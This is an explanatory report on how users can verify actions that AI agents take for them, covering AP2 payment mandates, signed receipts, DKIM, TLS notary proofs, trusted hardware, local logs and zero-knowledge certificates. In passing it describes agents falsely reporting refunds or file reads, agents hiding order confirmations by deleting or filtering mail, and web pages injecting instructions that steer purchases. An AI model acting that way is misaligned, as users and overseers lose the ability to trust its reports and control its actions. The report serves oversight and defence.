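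The work was still at an early stage in the autumn of 2026. In September, Andrew Shikiar, the alliance's chief executive, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents were already completing purchases on Mastercard's Agent Pay platform. But he listed giving shops and banks a cryptographic way to verify that an agent is acting for a real person among the tasks still ahead. In early October, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) covered another proposal, a draft from EMVCo, the body that manages the technical specifications for chip cards. The draft would let payment companies register what a consumer had authorised and retrieve it before, during or after a transaction. That might fill AP2's gap around retrieval, at least for the companies.

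People are already shopping through agents. Birch (2026) notes in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that Visa announced live agent transactions in July, and that Meta called shopping the most common use of its Muse agent, with purchases averaging over $200. These reports do not show that anyone used an AP2 mandate or a Verifiable Intent credential. Mastercard said in March that it would build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay within months, and AP2's sample programs use mock payment services.

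### The shirt case in mandates

In the original shirt case, the user asked the agent to find a shirt but not to buy it. Such requests are probably common, since PYMNTS found that 56% of consumers would let an agent search and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

Luitel, who described the case in Fortune, would translate this request into three limits: search for 15 minutes, make no purchase, and pass no purchasing power to another agent. AP2 has no fields for any of them. Under AP2, the user forbids a purchase by signing nothing. The agent can still fill a basket and get the shop to sign an order for $29, but the shop must not complete that order without a Checkout Mandate. If the agent signs its own closed mandate, the shop will find no user approval behind it and must refuse the order and return a signed error receipt. That receipt would be good evidence that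 the agent had tried to buy.

If the agent gives up when the shop asks for a mandate, there may be no receipt, because a receipt must include the hash of the corresponding mandate. The user also gets no signed record of having said no. But the agent doesn't buy the shirt, which is presumably what this user cares about most.

Suppose the user did want the agent to buy a shirt for under $30 by Friday evening, and the user's own device holds the approving key. The documents might then look like this, with invented names and hashes cut to four characters.

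| Document | Signer | Main fields | Its hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | User | Shop: Corner Shirts; items: SH-101 (blue, medium) or SH-204 (white, medium); quantity: 1; agent's public key; expiry: Friday, 18:00 | 51ab |
| Open Payment Mandate | User | Amount: up to 2999 US cents; payee: Corner Shirts; open Checkout Mandate: 51ab; agent's public key; expiry: Friday, 18:00 | 2d96 |
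| Order | Shop | One SH-101; total: $29.00 | 7c1e |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | Agent | Order: 7c1e; open mandate: 51ab | 83d0 |
| Closed Payment Mandate | Agent | Order: 7c1e; open mandate: 2d96; payee: Corner Shirts; amount: 2900 US cents; card ending 4242 | e4f7 |
| Checkout Receipt | Shop | Result: success; mandate: 83d0; order number: 5518 | |
| Payment Receipt | Payment processor | Result: success; mandate: e4f7; payment number: 9043 | |

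The hash 7c1e ties the payment to the order, 51ab and 2d96 tie the agent's choice to the user's limits, and 83d0 and e4f7 tie the receipts to the mandates. If the agent picks a $39 shirt from the list, the credential provider must refuse to release the payment because the price exceeds the $29.99 limit. If it picks SH-350, the shop must refuse because that item is not on the list. A different shop would fail both checks. If Corner Shirts later presents an order for $39 and claims that the user accepted it, the altered order's hash will not match 7c1e.

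The split also means a shop that uses an outside payment processor need not learn that the customer would have paid up to $29.99. That price limit is in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the payment companies.

### From a sentence to signed limits

The table also shows how much of the user's request the agent had to fill in. The user said "a shirt", but AP2 matches items by their product numbers, so the agent chose two shirts from the catalogue and left out the others. It also had to decide what "under $30" meant. The limit applies to the whole payment, so a $29 shirt with $5 delivery would fail at 3400 cents. Some users would want delivery to count towards the limit, but others would be annoyed that the purchase failed.

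A mistake at this stage passes every later check. If the agent lists shirts in the wrong size, the shop will correctly confirm that the order matches the mandate. Programs may also disagree about units. AP2 defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but its example of that field is 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one program writes 3000 to mean $30 and another reads the number as dollars, the second will treat the user as having authorised up to $3,000.

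The main protection is that the user sees the limits before signing. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it believes it should buy, and the trusted surface then displays the mandate. This helps if the screen shows "blue or white, medium, $29.99 including delivery", but much less if it shows SH-101 and SH-204. Even if the screen is clear, the user still has to notice what is missing, such as a shirt in their favourite colour that the agent never listed.

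The open mandates in AP2 have no field for the user's original sentence, so the operator may still hold the only copy. This could be fixed if the user's device signed the sentence along with the limits. The change would be small because the format allows extra fields, but the user might not want the shop to read the sentence. Signing it would stop either side from changing the words afterwards, though it would not settle what the user meant.

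Even if the translation is correct, a malicious web page might steer the agent towards the shirt with the worse fabric. AP2's design allows for this and relies on the limits to cap the loss. That seems adequate for a $30 shirt, but a user who allows $1,000 for concert tickets could have valid signatures at every step and still lose all of it on seats behind a pillar.

In such a case the evidence works against the user. Mastercard lists chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a card payment, among the risks merchants face when they cannot prove that an agent had authority. A mandate supplies that proof. This is fair when the user approved the purchase and later changed their mind, but a user who carelessly approved loose limits may be worse off than with no mandate.

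### Purchases outside the protocol

The agent in the original case bought the shirt with a standing access token, so AP2 would have helped only if the shop had required a mandate. A shop that does not support mandates can report this in an error, and the agent's software may then try an ordinary purchase instead. An agent with access to the user's account and saved card could complete that purchase, perhaps without the user noticing.

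If a shop accepts orders with or without a mandate, a missing mandate proves little, because the order may have come from either the agent or the user. The user would do better to give the agent a token that allows searching but not checkout, if the shop offers one. Shops could also require a mandate for every order from an agent, but they would first need to recognise agents. EMVCo may develop ways to identify agents and to mark payments that involve them, according to PYMNTS.

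AP2's receipts also don't prove delivery. "Success" on the Checkout Receipt means that the shop accepted the order, and on the Payment Receipt that the payment went through. Neither shows that a parcel arrived or that it contained a blue shirt in medium. Stone (2026), in *VCAP-AP2 Binding*, pointed out that version 0.1 of AP2 could hold a payment until "delivery-confirmation" but didn't define what counted as confirmation. Version 0.2 adds no delivery receipt.

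Stone, who works for SwarmSync.AI, proposes that a separate verifier check the delivery before the seller gets the money. In the example, the verifier opens a web page and looks for the words "Project completed". Such a check may suit digital work, but it's weak evidence even there, because a seller can put those words on an unfinished project. The verifier and the marketplace also protect the result with a shared secret key, which has the same drawback for the buyer as the codes in Basu's receipts. For a shirt, the best evidence available would probably be a signed statement from the courier. That would show that a parcel reached an address, but the user would still have to open it to check what was inside.

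## Who should sign the record of an agent's action?

A mandate records what the user allowed, and AP2's signed receipts cover only purchases. An agent also searches inboxes, cancels bookings and files forms, and someone has to record and sign those actions too. Who signs determines which false records the user can detect.

A request passes through up to four places where someone could sign it. The agent's language model generates the request. The *runtime*, the ordinary software around the model, carries it out. Some operators also run a *gateway*, a separate program that checks requests and blocks forbidden ones. Finally, the service receives the request.

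| Signer | Who could forge a receipt | What the receipt can expose | What it can't expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The agent, anyone who takes it over, the operator | Later changes by someone without the key | The agent's own false statements |
| Runtime | The operator, anyone who takes over the runtime | False claims by the model about what it did | Changes by the operator |
| Operator's gateway | The operator, anyone who takes over the gateway | False claims by the model or the runtime | Changes by the operator, requests that bypass the gateway |
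| Service | The service, anyone who steals its key | False claims by the agent or the operator about what the service received | The service's own false statements, actions elsewhere |

The operator controls the keys of the agent, the runtime and the gateway, so their receipts are all *operator-signed*. Only a *service-signed* receipt comes from outside the operator's systems. (An operator-signed receipt may be enough for someone who runs an agent on their own computer.)

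### Receipts signed by the agent

An agent that signs its own receipts also chooses what goes into them. If it wrongly concludes that it cancelled a booking, or a malicious web page tricks it into reporting a cancellation that never happened, the false receipt will still have a valid signature. The signature stops outsiders from altering the record later, but not the operator, who runs the agent's software and can copy its key.

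A second signature helps somewhat. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design called AgentBound, in which the agent signs the receipt first. An enforcement service, which checks the action against a policy, then signs the receipt, the agent's signature and its own decision as one block. If the two keys are kept apart, the agent can't fake the service's approval of a forbidden action, and the service can't fake a request from the agent. But a company that holds both keys can do either.

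### Receipts signed by the runtime

A runtime can do better than the agent because it records the request it carried out and not the model's description of it. Basu built a system called NabaOS on this principle. Besides the fields described earlier, each receipt has an identifier, the duration and a set of "facts", which are values that the runtime copies from the output, such as a sender's name or a price. (Like the count of results, the facts are missing from the printed formula for the protective code.)

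Suppose a user asks whether Alice has written to them:

1. The model requests an email search.
2. The runtime performs the search and stores a receipt. It shows three results, with Alice as the sender and "Deadline update" as a subject.
3. The runtime gives the model the search results and the receipt's identifier, but neither the secret key nor the full receipt.
4. The model writes its answer. It labels each claim with the kind of evidence behind it and the identifier of the supporting receipt.
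5. A checking program looks up the receipt, verifies its code and compares the claim with its contents.
6. The user sees the answer with a trust rating, from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded".

The model can't forge a receipt because it never has the signing key, and if it makes up an identifier, the checking program finds no matching receipt. The labels for claims come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classified the sources of knowledge. "Alice sent three emails" counts as direct observation, so the number must match the receipt. "Alice seems worried" counts as inference, so the program checks only that there were emails from Alice. "Alice hasn't written" needs a receipt with zero results.

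This kind of check suits the failures that researchers have measured most carefully. The customer service agent that announced a $686 refund would have had no receipt for it. If an agent that claimed to have read every file could open files only through the runtime, missing receipts would show which ones it had skipped. Receipts can also reveal an action that the model left out of its answer, because no claim would match that action's receipt.

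Basu tested the system on 1,800 invented scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Each consisted of a user's request, simulated tool outputs and an agent's response. Six hundred responses were correct, and the other 1,200 each contained one of six types of error, with 200 of each type. The results below compare the system with a classifier that looked for signs of error in the response.

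| Inserted error | Caught by NabaOS | Caught by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 65% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% | 60% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% | 68% |
| Wrong number of results | 87.6% | 71% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% | 72% |
| Source that the agent never opened | 78.4% | 58% |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six error types were equally common and their detection rates average 87%. NabaOS wrongly flagged 4% of the correct responses and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Asking the model the same question twice and comparing its answers took 3 to 5 seconds and caught only 45% of the errors.

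These rates are probably higher than a user would see in practice, because Basu inserted the errors by rule, such as changing "3 emails" to "5 emails", and several of the error types correspond directly to a field in the receipt. A model that found the right three emails but summarised them misleadingly could pass. The model also has to supply the labels itself. Claude did so in about 92% of responses and open-weight models in about 85%, and the program treats a response without labels as having no evidence. Basu acknowledges that a consistently dishonest model could label its guesses as observations.

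None of this protects the user from the operator, who runs the runtime, holds the key and stores the receipts. An operator could create a receipt for a search that never took place, or delete the receipt for an unwanted purchase and tell the user that nothing happened. An attacker who took over the runtime could do the same.

### Receipts signed by the operator's gateway

A gateway runs separately from the agent, so an attacker who takes over the agent and its runtime does not automatically get the gateway's key. The gateway also receives requests before they leave the operator's systems and can block them. In the shirt case, a gateway configured to block checkout could have stopped the order and signed a record of the attempt.

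Several proposals for such records appeared in 2026 as Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it. Each draft carries a standard notice that it should be cited only as "work in progress". The three below are proposals by individuals and are not IETF standards.

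*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes a gateway for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to outside software. Each receipt contains the tool's name, the gateway's decision, the time and the signer's identity. It may also include a reason and a hash of the policy the gateway applied. In one example, the gateway denies an agent's request to use a tool called "delete_database" because the agent's trust level is too low.

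Farley stresses that an "allow" receipt shows only that the gateway permitted the action. If a user finds one for a rent payment, the payment may still have failed or never started. To record the outcome, the operator would need to issue another receipt after the tool responded, and even that would contain only the part of the response that the gateway received.

*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) defines a receipt meant to record more of what followed. It identifies the agent and the action, and includes a hash of the action's details, a risk level and one of seven statuses, such as BLOCKED, SIMULATED or EXECUTED. But EXECUTED means only that the gateway sent the request or tried to. The receipt can also name a person who approved the action, but the operator supplies that name as ordinary text, so the receipt passes the same checks even if the person named never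 saw the request.

In *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026), the signer is a program that runs on the same machine as the agent and enforces the operator's rules. Each receipt records the action's type and details, the time, and whether the action succeeded, and can also name the agent and the user. Sahu warns that anyone who obtains the signing key can produce a well-formed log of events that never happened. An action that the signer does not record leaves no trace.

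The drafts also differ in how much a signer may record. Farley forbids raw prompts and tool arguments in receipts, to protect privacy. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems that control agents' actions, requires the tool's parameters, the context of the decision, the person the agent acted for and the outcome. A user in a dispute would learn much more from the fuller record, but its theft would also expose much more information.

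An operator might add signatures to make its receipts look more independent, so Toraman's draft distinguishes five possible relationships between two signers: the same key, different keys under one administrator, different roles in one organisation, different organisations, and unknown. Only different organisations count as independent. A checker must compare the keys themselves, because an operator could register one key under two names. Toraman reports that none of the draft's checking programs can yet establish that two signers belong to different organisations.

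Farley addresses a similar trick, in which a gateway attaches evidence to a receipt, for instance that the user consented. The checker may treat this evidence as independent support only if another party signed it, with a key that the checker obtained separately and knows is outside the gateway's control. The same caution applies to the receipt's own key, because a forger could sign a false receipt and enclose the matching public key to make the signature appear valid. Farley banned reliance on enclosed keys after a public test exposed this problem in an earlier version.

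A correctly signed record can still contradict itself. Toraman created five faulty receipts for a wire transfer with the risk level CRITICAL and ran them through five checking programs. All 25 checks passed. One receipt listed the transfer as executed but described the party behind it as a simulation, so the operator could later have called the transfer a rehearsal while the other side called it real. Another was dated the 45th day of the 13th month. Toraman's draft forbids all five errors, but the programs did not yet enforce these rules.

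### Receipts signed by the service

The remaining candidate is the service, which receives what the agent actually sent and usually belongs to a different company. Figuera compares the arrangement to Apple's Find My network, in which passing iPhones report the position of a lost tag in messages that only its owner can decrypt. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the agent is like the tag, and every service it contacts is a potential witness.

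The service needs the user's public key to encrypt the receipt. It can't ask the agent for the key, because a corrupt agent could supply someone else's and leave the user with receipts they couldn't read. Sello therefore puts the user's key in the agent's access token, which the token's issuer signs. If the agent swaps the key, the issuer's signature no longer matches. This works only if the operator can't issue tokens itself, since a dishonest issuer could put in any key.

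When the agent makes a request, the service does the following:

1. It verifies the issuer's signature on the token and takes out the user's public key.
2. It carries out the request or refuses it.
3. It writes the receipt's contents, including hashes of the request and the response. It can add fields of its own.
4. It encrypts the contents with the user's public key.
5. It signs the encrypted contents with its own secret key, together with an unencrypted header. The header includes a hash of the token, which works as a label for finding the receipt.
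6. It sends the receipt to a public transparency log, a list designed to reveal later changes.
7. The log returns an inclusion proof, which shows that the receipt is on the list.

The user, or more realistically a program working for them, then takes these steps:

1. Hash a copy of the agent's token to get the label.
2. Ask the log for receipts with that label.
3. Check that each receipt names the log that returned it.
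4. Verify the inclusion proof.
5. Look up the service's public key in a registry.
6. Verify the service's signature.
7. Decrypt the contents with the user's secret key.
8. Compare the contents with what the agent reported.

If the agent claims it only searched for shirts, but the shop has signed a receipt for an order, the user can see the contradiction without the operator's help. The operator can't forge or alter the receipt because it doesn't have the shop's key.

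Receipts take little storage or computing time. A receipt in Figuera's implementation is 467 bytes, whatever the size of the request, because it contains hashes instead of the full text. On an Apple M2 laptop, creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took about 0.28. At those speeds, a service handling 1,000 requests a second would use just under half of one processor core on receipts. Checking 100,000 receipts in a batch would take the user about 32 seconds.

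These times exclude the network and the public log. Figuera used a simulated log inside the same program, so the tests don't show how long a real log would take to accept a receipt. To avoid delaying the user, the service could respond to the agent immediately and submit the receipt in the background, but a crash between the two steps could leave a completed action without a receipt.

### What a hash leaves out

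Sello's small size limits what a user can learn from a receipt. Suppose the user decrypts a receipt from a shop and finds the action type "tools/call", the result "success" and the request hash c8e1 (shortened, as before). They can tell that the agent made a successful request, but not whether it searched for a shirt or bought one.

To find out, the user needs the original request. If the operator supplies it, the user can hash it and compare the result with c8e1. A false version, such as a search in place of an order, would not match. But if the operator claims to have lost the request, the user has only a signed hash of a request they can't read. The shop may have kept a copy, but it would have to be willing to share it.

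The simplest remedy is for the shop to use the optional fields to write "order, one blue shirt, $29" in plain words inside the encrypted part. Sello allows this but does not require it. An ordinary user would probably find those words more useful than the two hashes.

### Dishonest services and stolen keys

A service-signed receipt is only as reliable as the service is honest. A hotel could sign a receipt for a cancellation and then charge the guest anyway, but the receipt would at least be evidence against the hotel. Collusion between the service and the agent's operator is worse. If an agent never sent a cancellation, the hotel could help the operator cover up the failure by signing a false receipt that would pass every check.

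Figuera suggests looking for corroborating receipts from other services. A genuine purchase should leave receipts from both the shop and the payment company, so faking one would require both to lie. This is an additional safeguard, not a cryptographic guarantee, and it does little for an action that involves only one service, such as sending an email. If the same company runs the agent and the mailbox, the "service-signed" receipt also comes from the agent's operator. Under Toraman's categories, this would count as different keys under one administrator, or at best as different roles in one organisation.

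A dishonest service could also sign the same event twice, so that one order looks like two. Sello treats receipts as duplicates if they have the same service key, token, action type, hashes and time to the second. That would catch a simple copy, but the service writes the time itself and could change it by a minute to avoid the check.

Anyone who steals a service's key can sign receipts in its name. When a service discovers a theft, Sello's registry lists the key as revoked from a certain time, and the user rejects receipts that the log recorded at or after that time. The rule uses the log's clock because a thief could write any date inside the receipt.

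If a thief steals a shop's signing key on Monday and the shop revokes it from Wednesday, forgeries logged on Monday and Tuesday still pass. The shop could backdate the revocation to Monday, but users would also have to reject genuine receipts from those two days. Sello lets users keep a copy of the registry for up to 24 hours, so some might go on accepting new forgeries until Thursday. Without a log, the damage could spread further. Farley notes that a stolen signing key makes every receipt signed with it suspect.

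The registry also needs a trustworthy operator. Sello's first version uses a single signed file that matches keys to services, and whoever controls it could list a false key under a bank's name. Figuera calls this file a stopgap and expects later versions to use an established identity system.

### What is in use

In May 2026, Figuera reported that no services had adopted Sello. A narrower kind of service signing does have published, working code. x402 is a protocol that lets programs pay for individual web requests. Its *Signed Offers & Receipts* describes how a seller can sign an offer before payment and a receipt afterwards. The offer contains the item's web address, the price, the seller's payment address and an expiry time. The receipt contains the web address, the buyer's wallet address, the payment network and the time.

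The documentation presents these receipts as proof of delivery, which seems to overstate what they prove. The receipt has no hash of the data that the seller sent, so a seller who delivered an empty file could sign the same receipt. It doesn't include the price either, so the buyer must keep the matching offer. It can include a reference to the payment transaction, but this is off by default. As in AP2, the user depends on the agent to pass the documents on. Sello's public log avoids this by letting the user fetch receipts directly.

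Operator-signed receipts are further along. Farley lists 11 implementations, which together get more than 10,000 downloads a month. Eight come from Farley's own projects, ScopeBlind and Veritas Acta. The other three are a Microsoft toolkit that reads receipts, Amazon software that evaluates policies, and a public log in which Farley has tested storing receipts. Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a program, since automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. Sahu reports that commercial Mac software already uses the format in the third draft, both on individual devices and across companies, but gives no number of users.

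None of these sources describes a bank, airline or public office that signs receipts for what a customer's agent did. For most actions a user would want to check, any signed record available today probably comes from the operator.

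## What proof can a user get when the service will not sign?

Few services sign receipts for what an agent did, but many already tell their customers about each transaction. A shop emails an order confirmation, a bank sends an alert to the customer's phone, and both keep a history that the customer can log in to read. The user can check these records without the agent's help. If an agent claims that it only looked at shirts, an order confirmation would show that it bought something. If an agent reports a refund, as one in Advani's tests falsely did, the user can look for the money in their bank account.

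These notifications have gaps. A bank alert shows the amount and the payee but not the goods, and a message to a landlord usually produces no notification at all. A missing notification is weak evidence that an action failed, because refunds take days and confirmations end up in spam.

The agent may also be able to keep confirmations from the user. An agent that opens a shop account for the user might register its own email address, and one with access to the user's mailbox can delete a confirmation or create a filter that hides it. Users are safer if confirmations go to an inbox the agent can't open and bank alerts go to a phone it can't control.

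### Signed confirmation emails

Most confirmation emails already carry a digital signature, although mail programs rarely display it. The signature follows a standard called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), which helps mail providers detect forged senders. A shop that has never heard of agent receipts may therefore be signing something close to one. It works as follows:

1. The shop's mail server computes a hash of the email's text.
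2. The server signs this hash together with some of the header lines, usually including the sender, recipient, subject and date.
3. It adds the signature to the email, along with the shop's domain name and a label for the key.
4. Anyone who wants to check the email looks up the public key in the domain name system, the internet's address directory, where the shop has published it.
5. They recompute the hash and verify the signature.

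A confirmation that the agent had altered or invented would fail this check. The agent could still send a validly signed email from a domain with a similar name, so the user also has to check that the domain belongs to the shop. (Many small shops send mail through a sales platform, and the platform's domain may appear instead.)

A genuine email can fail the check for ordinary reasons. Shops replace their keys from time to time and remove the old public key from the directory, so if a dispute begins a year later, there may be no key to check against unless someone saved a copy. Forwarding the email creates a new message without the shop's signature, so a bank that receives it has only the user's word for what the shop wrote. The user should save the original message as a file, with all its headers, and send that instead. Some office mail systems break the signature even earlier by adding a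 warning banner to the text.

A signature is no help if the agent deletes the email. A rule that copies incoming mail to a second mailbox would help, as long as the agent can't change the rule. The signature also reduces privacy, since anyone who obtains the email can verify it.

### Proving what a website displayed

For actions that produce no email, the best evidence may be a page in the user's account. Logging in and reading it is usually enough to satisfy the user. Convincing a bank is harder, because anyone can edit a screenshot.

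The encryption on web connections doesn't solve this. A browser and a website use a protocol called TLS to agree on secret keys, and both use the same keys to encrypt data and to compute codes that reveal tampering. The browser can use these codes to check that the data came from the site, but as with the codes in Basu's receipts, the user can't use them to prove it to an outsider, because the user could have computed them too. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) therefore compares a web session record made by the user alone to a screenshot. The cryptography company TACEO points out that a proof about an email, unlike one about web data, needs no second party, because only the sender has the signing key.

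The solution for websites is to give part of the user's key to a witness. Suppose the key is 58, and the site computes a record's code by multiplying its fingerprint by the key and taking the remainder after dividing by 101. The shop's page lists SHIRT 39, which had the fingerprint 20 in the earlier example, so its code is 49. A user with the whole key could compute the code for SHIRT 29, which is 92, and claim that the page showed the lower price.

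Now suppose the user's device holds 21 and the witness holds 37, which add up to 58. Neither can compute a valid code alone, but they can check one together. For SHIRT 39, the device's share gives 16 and the witness's share gives 33, and the sum is 49. (With numbers this simple, the user could work out the key from a single record and its code. Real schemes prevent that, and they also prevent the witness from reading the record.)

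A protocol called DECO splits the key in this way, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains. TLSNotary, open-source software from the Ethereum Foundation, uses the same approach and calls the witness a *notary*. A user could prove an order like this:

1. The user's device and the notary jointly open a connection to the shop, so that each holds part of the key.
2. The device logs in and requests the order history. The notary helps to encrypt the request without seeing it.
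3. The shop sends the page as it would to any visitor, and it can't tell that a notary is involved.
4. The device commits to the encrypted page, so it can't change the page later.
5. The notary signs the commitment and a commitment to the site's identity.
6. The user reveals the line with the order, hides the rest of the page, and proves that the line matches the commitment.

The notary can't read the page, so the user doesn't have to trust it with the contents. But the bank has to trust the notary not to have worked with the user to fake the session. The bank can avoid this by acting as the notary itself, or reduce the risk by asking for signatures from several independent notaries. A notary also has to take part during the session. The user can usually prove an old order by opening a new session, but only if the shop still displays the order.

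TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster method, in which the notary passes the encrypted traffic between the user and the site. The user's device holds the whole key, but it can't substitute a false page because the notary keeps a copy of the traffic. Afterwards the device proves, without revealing the key, that it matches that traffic. This method is weaker in one respect, because an attacker who controlled the network between the notary and the site could redirect the connection to a fake site. The connection also reaches the site from the notary's address, and many sites block data-centre addresses.

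TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) reports how long one proof takes over simulated connections, with a 1 KB request and a 2 KB reply.

| Connection | Split key | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 5G mobile | 10.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Fibre | 3.6 seconds | 1.0 second |

The split-key method is slow mainly because the device must first upload about 30 MB, which takes around 52 seconds on a 5-megabit connection. The tests ran on a powerful desktop computer, so a phone may be slower. An order page could also be much larger than 2 KB, and with a 51 KB reply the proxy method took 7.3 seconds in a browser. These delays seem acceptable for an occasional dispute, but they would be annoying on every page an agent opens.

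The software is usable but unfinished. The TLSNotary project has released a first beta and reports that some applications already use it. Its roadmap, PSE's *TLSNotary*, lists support for TLS 1.3 as paused. That is the current version of the protocol, so for now a user would need a site that still accepts the older one. DECO is now part of a commercial product from Chainlink, which supplies outside data to blockchain programs.

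An operator could use the same technique to prove what its agent received from a website or a model provider. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) built a trading agent that attaches such a proof to the model's answer behind each trade, so the operator can't replace the answer with its own. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average. In separate tests with Claude Haiku 4.5, the first message in a conversation took 2.5 seconds with a proof and 1.8 without. By the 32nd message, the proof had raised the time to 6.6 seconds, because each request repeats the whole conversation.

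These proofs stop an operator from altering a reply but not from leaving one out. Grigor and colleagues also acknowledge that an operator could present an old proof as new, because their system doesn't establish when a session took place.

### Hardware that vouches for its software

A faster option is to run the software on a chip that can vouch for it. Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money for cryptocurrency, used to verify payments with a kind of TLS proof. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) describes how Peer switched to protected hardware at Amazon and cut the time from about 30 seconds to under one. (TLSNotary has an interest in the comparison and notes that its own proxy method now takes less than two seconds.)

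The hardware is a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer meant to stop the machine's owner from reading or changing a program as it runs. When the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of the program's code. It then signs an *attestation*, a statement that contains this hash and often the program's public key. A checker verifies the signature with the manufacturer's or cloud company's public key and compares the hash with that of the program they expected.

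This could strengthen the operator-signed receipts from the previous section. If Basu's receipt software ran on such hardware and used a public-key signature, the operator could not copy the signing key and forge receipts, but it could still withhold them or turn the machine off.

The user also needs to know what the hashed program does, because a matching hash shows only that the expected program loaded, not that the program is honest. To rule out a dishonest program, the operator has to publish source code that others can build into a program with the same hash, and someone has to read that code. Peer had promised to publish its code but had not done so by June 2026. Someone also has to check the attestation. On a phone, the operator's own app usually does this, and a user can't easily tell whether it has skipped the check.

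Attacks in 2025 and 2026 made attestations less reliable. In TEE.fail, reported in October 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025), researchers placed a device costing under $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from fully updated, protected Intel and AMD systems. In some cases, these included the keys that sign attestations. Someone with a signing key can attest that a program is running on protected hardware when it isn't. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD planned to fix the weakness behind TEE.fail. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical introduction to AMD's system, also cites Battering RAM, another attack that uses a cheap device attached to the memory.

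The attacker needs physical access to the server, as SecurityWeek explains. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* estimates that the attack would take 15 minutes, so security now depends largely on the data centre's guards and locks. Who owns the building therefore matters to a user who distrusts the operator. An operator with its own servers could carry out the attack itself, while one that rents servers from a large cloud company would need help from that company's staff. Flashbots, which runs services on this kind of hardware, proposes that both the chip's manufacturer and the data centre's operator vouch for the machine.

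*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) showed that an attacker could forge AMD attestations with software alone. Shen and Qin extracted the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys, and could then sign a valid attestation for any version of AMD's internal software, including versions that weren't running. They demonstrated the attack only on the first generation of processors with AMD's current protection system. The attacker needs full control of the server, which the company running it already has.

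Even with perfect hardware, known code can take the wrong action. An attested agent could run exactly the published program, read a web page with hidden instructions, and buy a shirt that the user didn't want. The attestation would still be correct, because it covers the code and not the agent's choices.

### A log on the user's own computer

People who run an agent on their own computer can keep the log themselves. Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that they are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what the agent does there. Zhang's program, PunkGo, is meant to be the only software that can write to the log. It checks whether the agent may act on a target, records the action, and links the entries with hashes so that later changes are detectable. The user can also require their own approval for certain actions, and PunkGo logs both the request and the answer.

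PunkGo typically logged an action in about 1.3 milliseconds or less and could handle around 400 actions a second, far more than a personal agent is likely to need. A proof that one entry belonged to a log of 10,000 was 448 bytes. In one test, Zhang changed an entry directly in the database, and its hash no longer matched the original log.

The log is less complete than Zhang's principle requires. The agent runs commands and places orders itself, then submits a report to PunkGo, which stores it without checking that it is true. If an agent buys a shirt and submits nothing, the log has no entry for the purchase. PunkGo also leaves out attempts that it rejects for breaking the user's limits, although a user might well want to know about them. Zhang suggests comparing the reports with the operating system's own record of what programs did, but PunkGo doesn't do this yet.

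Anyone with administrator access to the computer can stop PunkGo, rewrite the database and recompute all the hashes. An agent with that access could hide its mistakes. The user usually has it too, so a bank would have little reason to believe the log in a dispute. Regularly sending a hash of the whole log to an outside party would expose a rewrite, because the new log would not match the earlier hashes, but the original entries could still be false.

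A local log is also of little use to people whose agents run on a company's servers. Figuera designed service-signed receipts for that situation.

### Proofs that an action met a rule

An agent could prove that an action follows the user's rules before taking it, instead of recording the action afterwards. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes attaching such a proof to important actions. The system that receives the request checks the proof and refuses the action if the check fails. It doesn't need to trust the agent or see how the agent reached its decision.

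The method turns a rule into arithmetic, so that the result is zero if an action follows the rule and positive if it doesn't:

- "A equals B" becomes the square of A minus B, which is zero only if they are equal.
- "Both conditions hold" becomes the sum of their results, which is zero only if both are zero.
- "At least one condition holds" becomes the product, which is zero if either result is zero.
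- A limit, such as a maximum price, gives 0 if the action respects it and 1 if it doesn't.

Take the earlier mandate for one shirt, either SH-101 or SH-204, at no more than 2999 cents. The rule becomes

(item − 101)² × (item − 204)² + (quantity − 1)² + price check.

An order for one SH-101 at $29 (2900 cents) passes because every part is zero. An order for two gives 1 because the quantity is wrong. An order for one SH-101 at $39 also gives 1 because it fails the price check. An order for one SH-350 at $29 gives 249² × 146², or 1,321,613,316, so it also fails.

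The agent then produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a checker that the result is zero without revealing the private numbers used to calculate it. The shop could confirm that an order was within the user's budget without learning the budget. If the limits aren't secret, ordinary software can do the sum, as AP2's checks do, and the cryptography adds little.

The private numbers also have to come from a reliable source. If a rule requires the agent to choose the cheapest of three offers, and the agent keeps the two rejected offers secret, it could invent two higher prices and still produce a valid proof. To prevent this, the rule would have to require evidence for each price, such as the shop's signature or a TLS proof.

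Gabbay stresses that a certificate proves only that an action satisfies the rule as someone encoded it. The rule may be bad, or the software that translates it may contain a mistake. If the user forgot to specify a size, an order for a child's shirt would pass.

A certificate also can't show that the action took effect, because the agent produces it before acting. An agent could prove that a hotel cancellation request followed every rule and then never send it, or the hotel could receive the request and keep the booking. The user would still need a confirmation from the hotel.

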